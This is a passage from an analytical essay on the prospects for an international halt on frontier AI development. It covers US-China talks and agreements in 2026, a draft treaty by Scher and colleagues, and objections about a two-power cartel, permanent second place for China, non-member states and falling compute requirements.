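Only Scher and colleagues propose serious consequences for a violator beyond what the other side would do anyway. Their treaty is also the deepest, which fits the pattern that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. It is the furthest from anything governments have discussed.

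### What governments did in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin new talks on AI safety. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weak points. That is a good reason for the United States to talk, but it might also make China cautious about what it reveals.

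At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). The two governments still set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions a limit on training. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, added that the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

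Before the next meeting, Bessent said the two sides aimed to use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI and create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. Neither side has explained how this will work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That phrase does not appear in Bessent's account,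 and it creates no commitments until the governments define it.

The military understanding is shallow in the economists' sense, meaning that it changes little about what either country would have done without it. Generals in both countries probably want to keep control of major attacks anyway. Outsiders also cannot check whether a human made a decision. The understanding is useful mainly as practice in reaching any agreement about AI.

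The incident channel may be more useful for a future halt. In a trust dilemma, a misread accident can start a race that neither side wants, and a quick explanation could prevent that. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The channel would fit that first stage. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

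The United States' current position is to discuss accidents and misuse while keeping its lead in AI. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation. Bessent said afterwards that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

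Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, and China's government presents itself as the side that wants cooperation. This is encouraging but not very informative, because China gives up little by calling for restraint while the United States is refusing it. A country that is behind may also gain from any rule that slows the leader. An offer to admit inspectors would be much better evidence, since China would be giving something up.

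Britain has concentrated on bringing governments together and testing AI models. It hosted the 2023 summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration, and its AI Security Institute examines new models, sometimes before their release. That experience would be useful to anyone judging whether a halt could safely end. Britain could not bring about a halt by itself, however.

In the race models, the less frightened government decides whether there is a joint pause. Judging by public statements from 2026, that is the US government.

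### A cartel of two

States outside the Council have good reason to see Scher and colleagues' draft treaty as a cartel. The United States and China could change the treaty together, while other members could only suggest amendments, which the Council would not have to adopt. States that never signed would lose access to advanced chips and could face sabotage or attack for doing what the United States and China had done for years. Those two countries would also keep the models they have already trained.

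Scher and colleagues reply that the Council could grow, that other states could join its discussions, and that a small council can act quickly. They also argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so poorer countries would benefit from the treaty as much as rich ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that states will accept unequal rules in exchange for security and technology. It has 191 parties, although India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons.

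The reply is reasonable for countries with no prospect of frontier AI, which give up little. It is weaker for the governments whose companies supply the industry. These include Taiwan, home to TSMC, the Netherlands, home to ASML, and South Korea, which by MIRI's account has two of the three main suppliers of memory chips. A halt that relied on denying chips to outsiders would need these governments from the first day. They could reasonably demand a vote on the Council, and giving them one would slow its decisions but make its main penalty more dependable.

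Taiwan is a special case because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the treaty without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It already accepts international inspections of its nuclear sites under that treaty.

### Permanent second place

American officials make the second objection easy to understand. In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Bessent called the United States the world's AI leader and said that "China is second". In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist describes telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark in an opinion column, but it explains why a Chinese official might see an arms agreement as a way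 for the stronger side to gradually win.

Scher and colleagues' draft would narrow the gap between the United States and China in some ways. It gives China an equal veto, and its ceiling on training, set below the size of existing runs, would stop the United States from building on its best methods. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the draft's disadvantages. But the two countries would still be unequal. China has far fewer AI chips, and the draft would let each side keep running existing models on the chips it has, so the United States could run many more copies of better models for as long as the halt lasted.

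A treaty could offer China something in return, such as supervised access to more chips or a ceiling on the total computing power each side may use. Such concessions could lengthen a halt, since in Gan's model an agreement lasts longer when the state more tempted to break it gets better terms. But it would be hard to persuade the US government to make these concessions, because it has spent the year restricting China's access to chips. They would also have to be small enough not to shorten China's breakout time.

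The objection is strongest against a halt intended as permanent. If the treaty included a fair procedure for resuming development, China would accept second place for a few years and would not fall further behind in that time. A government that expects to overtake the United States soon would still refuse, but one that expects the gap to widen, as it might if AI increasingly speeds up AI research, should find a halt more attractive.

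### Non-members that race on

A pact between the two leaders leaves out every other state, and one reckless project could make their restraint pointless. MIRI also notes that researchers could move to countries outside the treaty, members could secretly do forbidden work there, and companies there could undercut those that comply. Each of these problems gives hesitant governments another reason to stay out.

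MIRI's main reply is that non-members would lack the chips. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outsider would find it very hard to rebuild the supply chain, and its existing chips would wear out. Members would also make it a crime to help banned research anywhere in the world. They would ban imports of AI services from outsiders and pay for former AI developers to move into safer work.

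This is a strong reply for the first few years, because frontier training takes thousands of chips and outsiders could not buy them in secret for long. The reply depends on both leaders joining. China is trying to copy every step of the supply chain, so a treaty without China would face a large rival that needs foreign suppliers less each year.

The weak point of a halt is research that reduces the computation needed for training. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would need about 500 years to do a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the computation needed for the same result fell sixfold a year, then after four years the cluster could match that run in under five months. MIRI thinks that a state with few chips would take many years to make such progress alone. However, the state could use other researchers' progress if they kept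 publishing it, so MIRI's argument holds only if the ban on research works in nearly every country with capable researchers.
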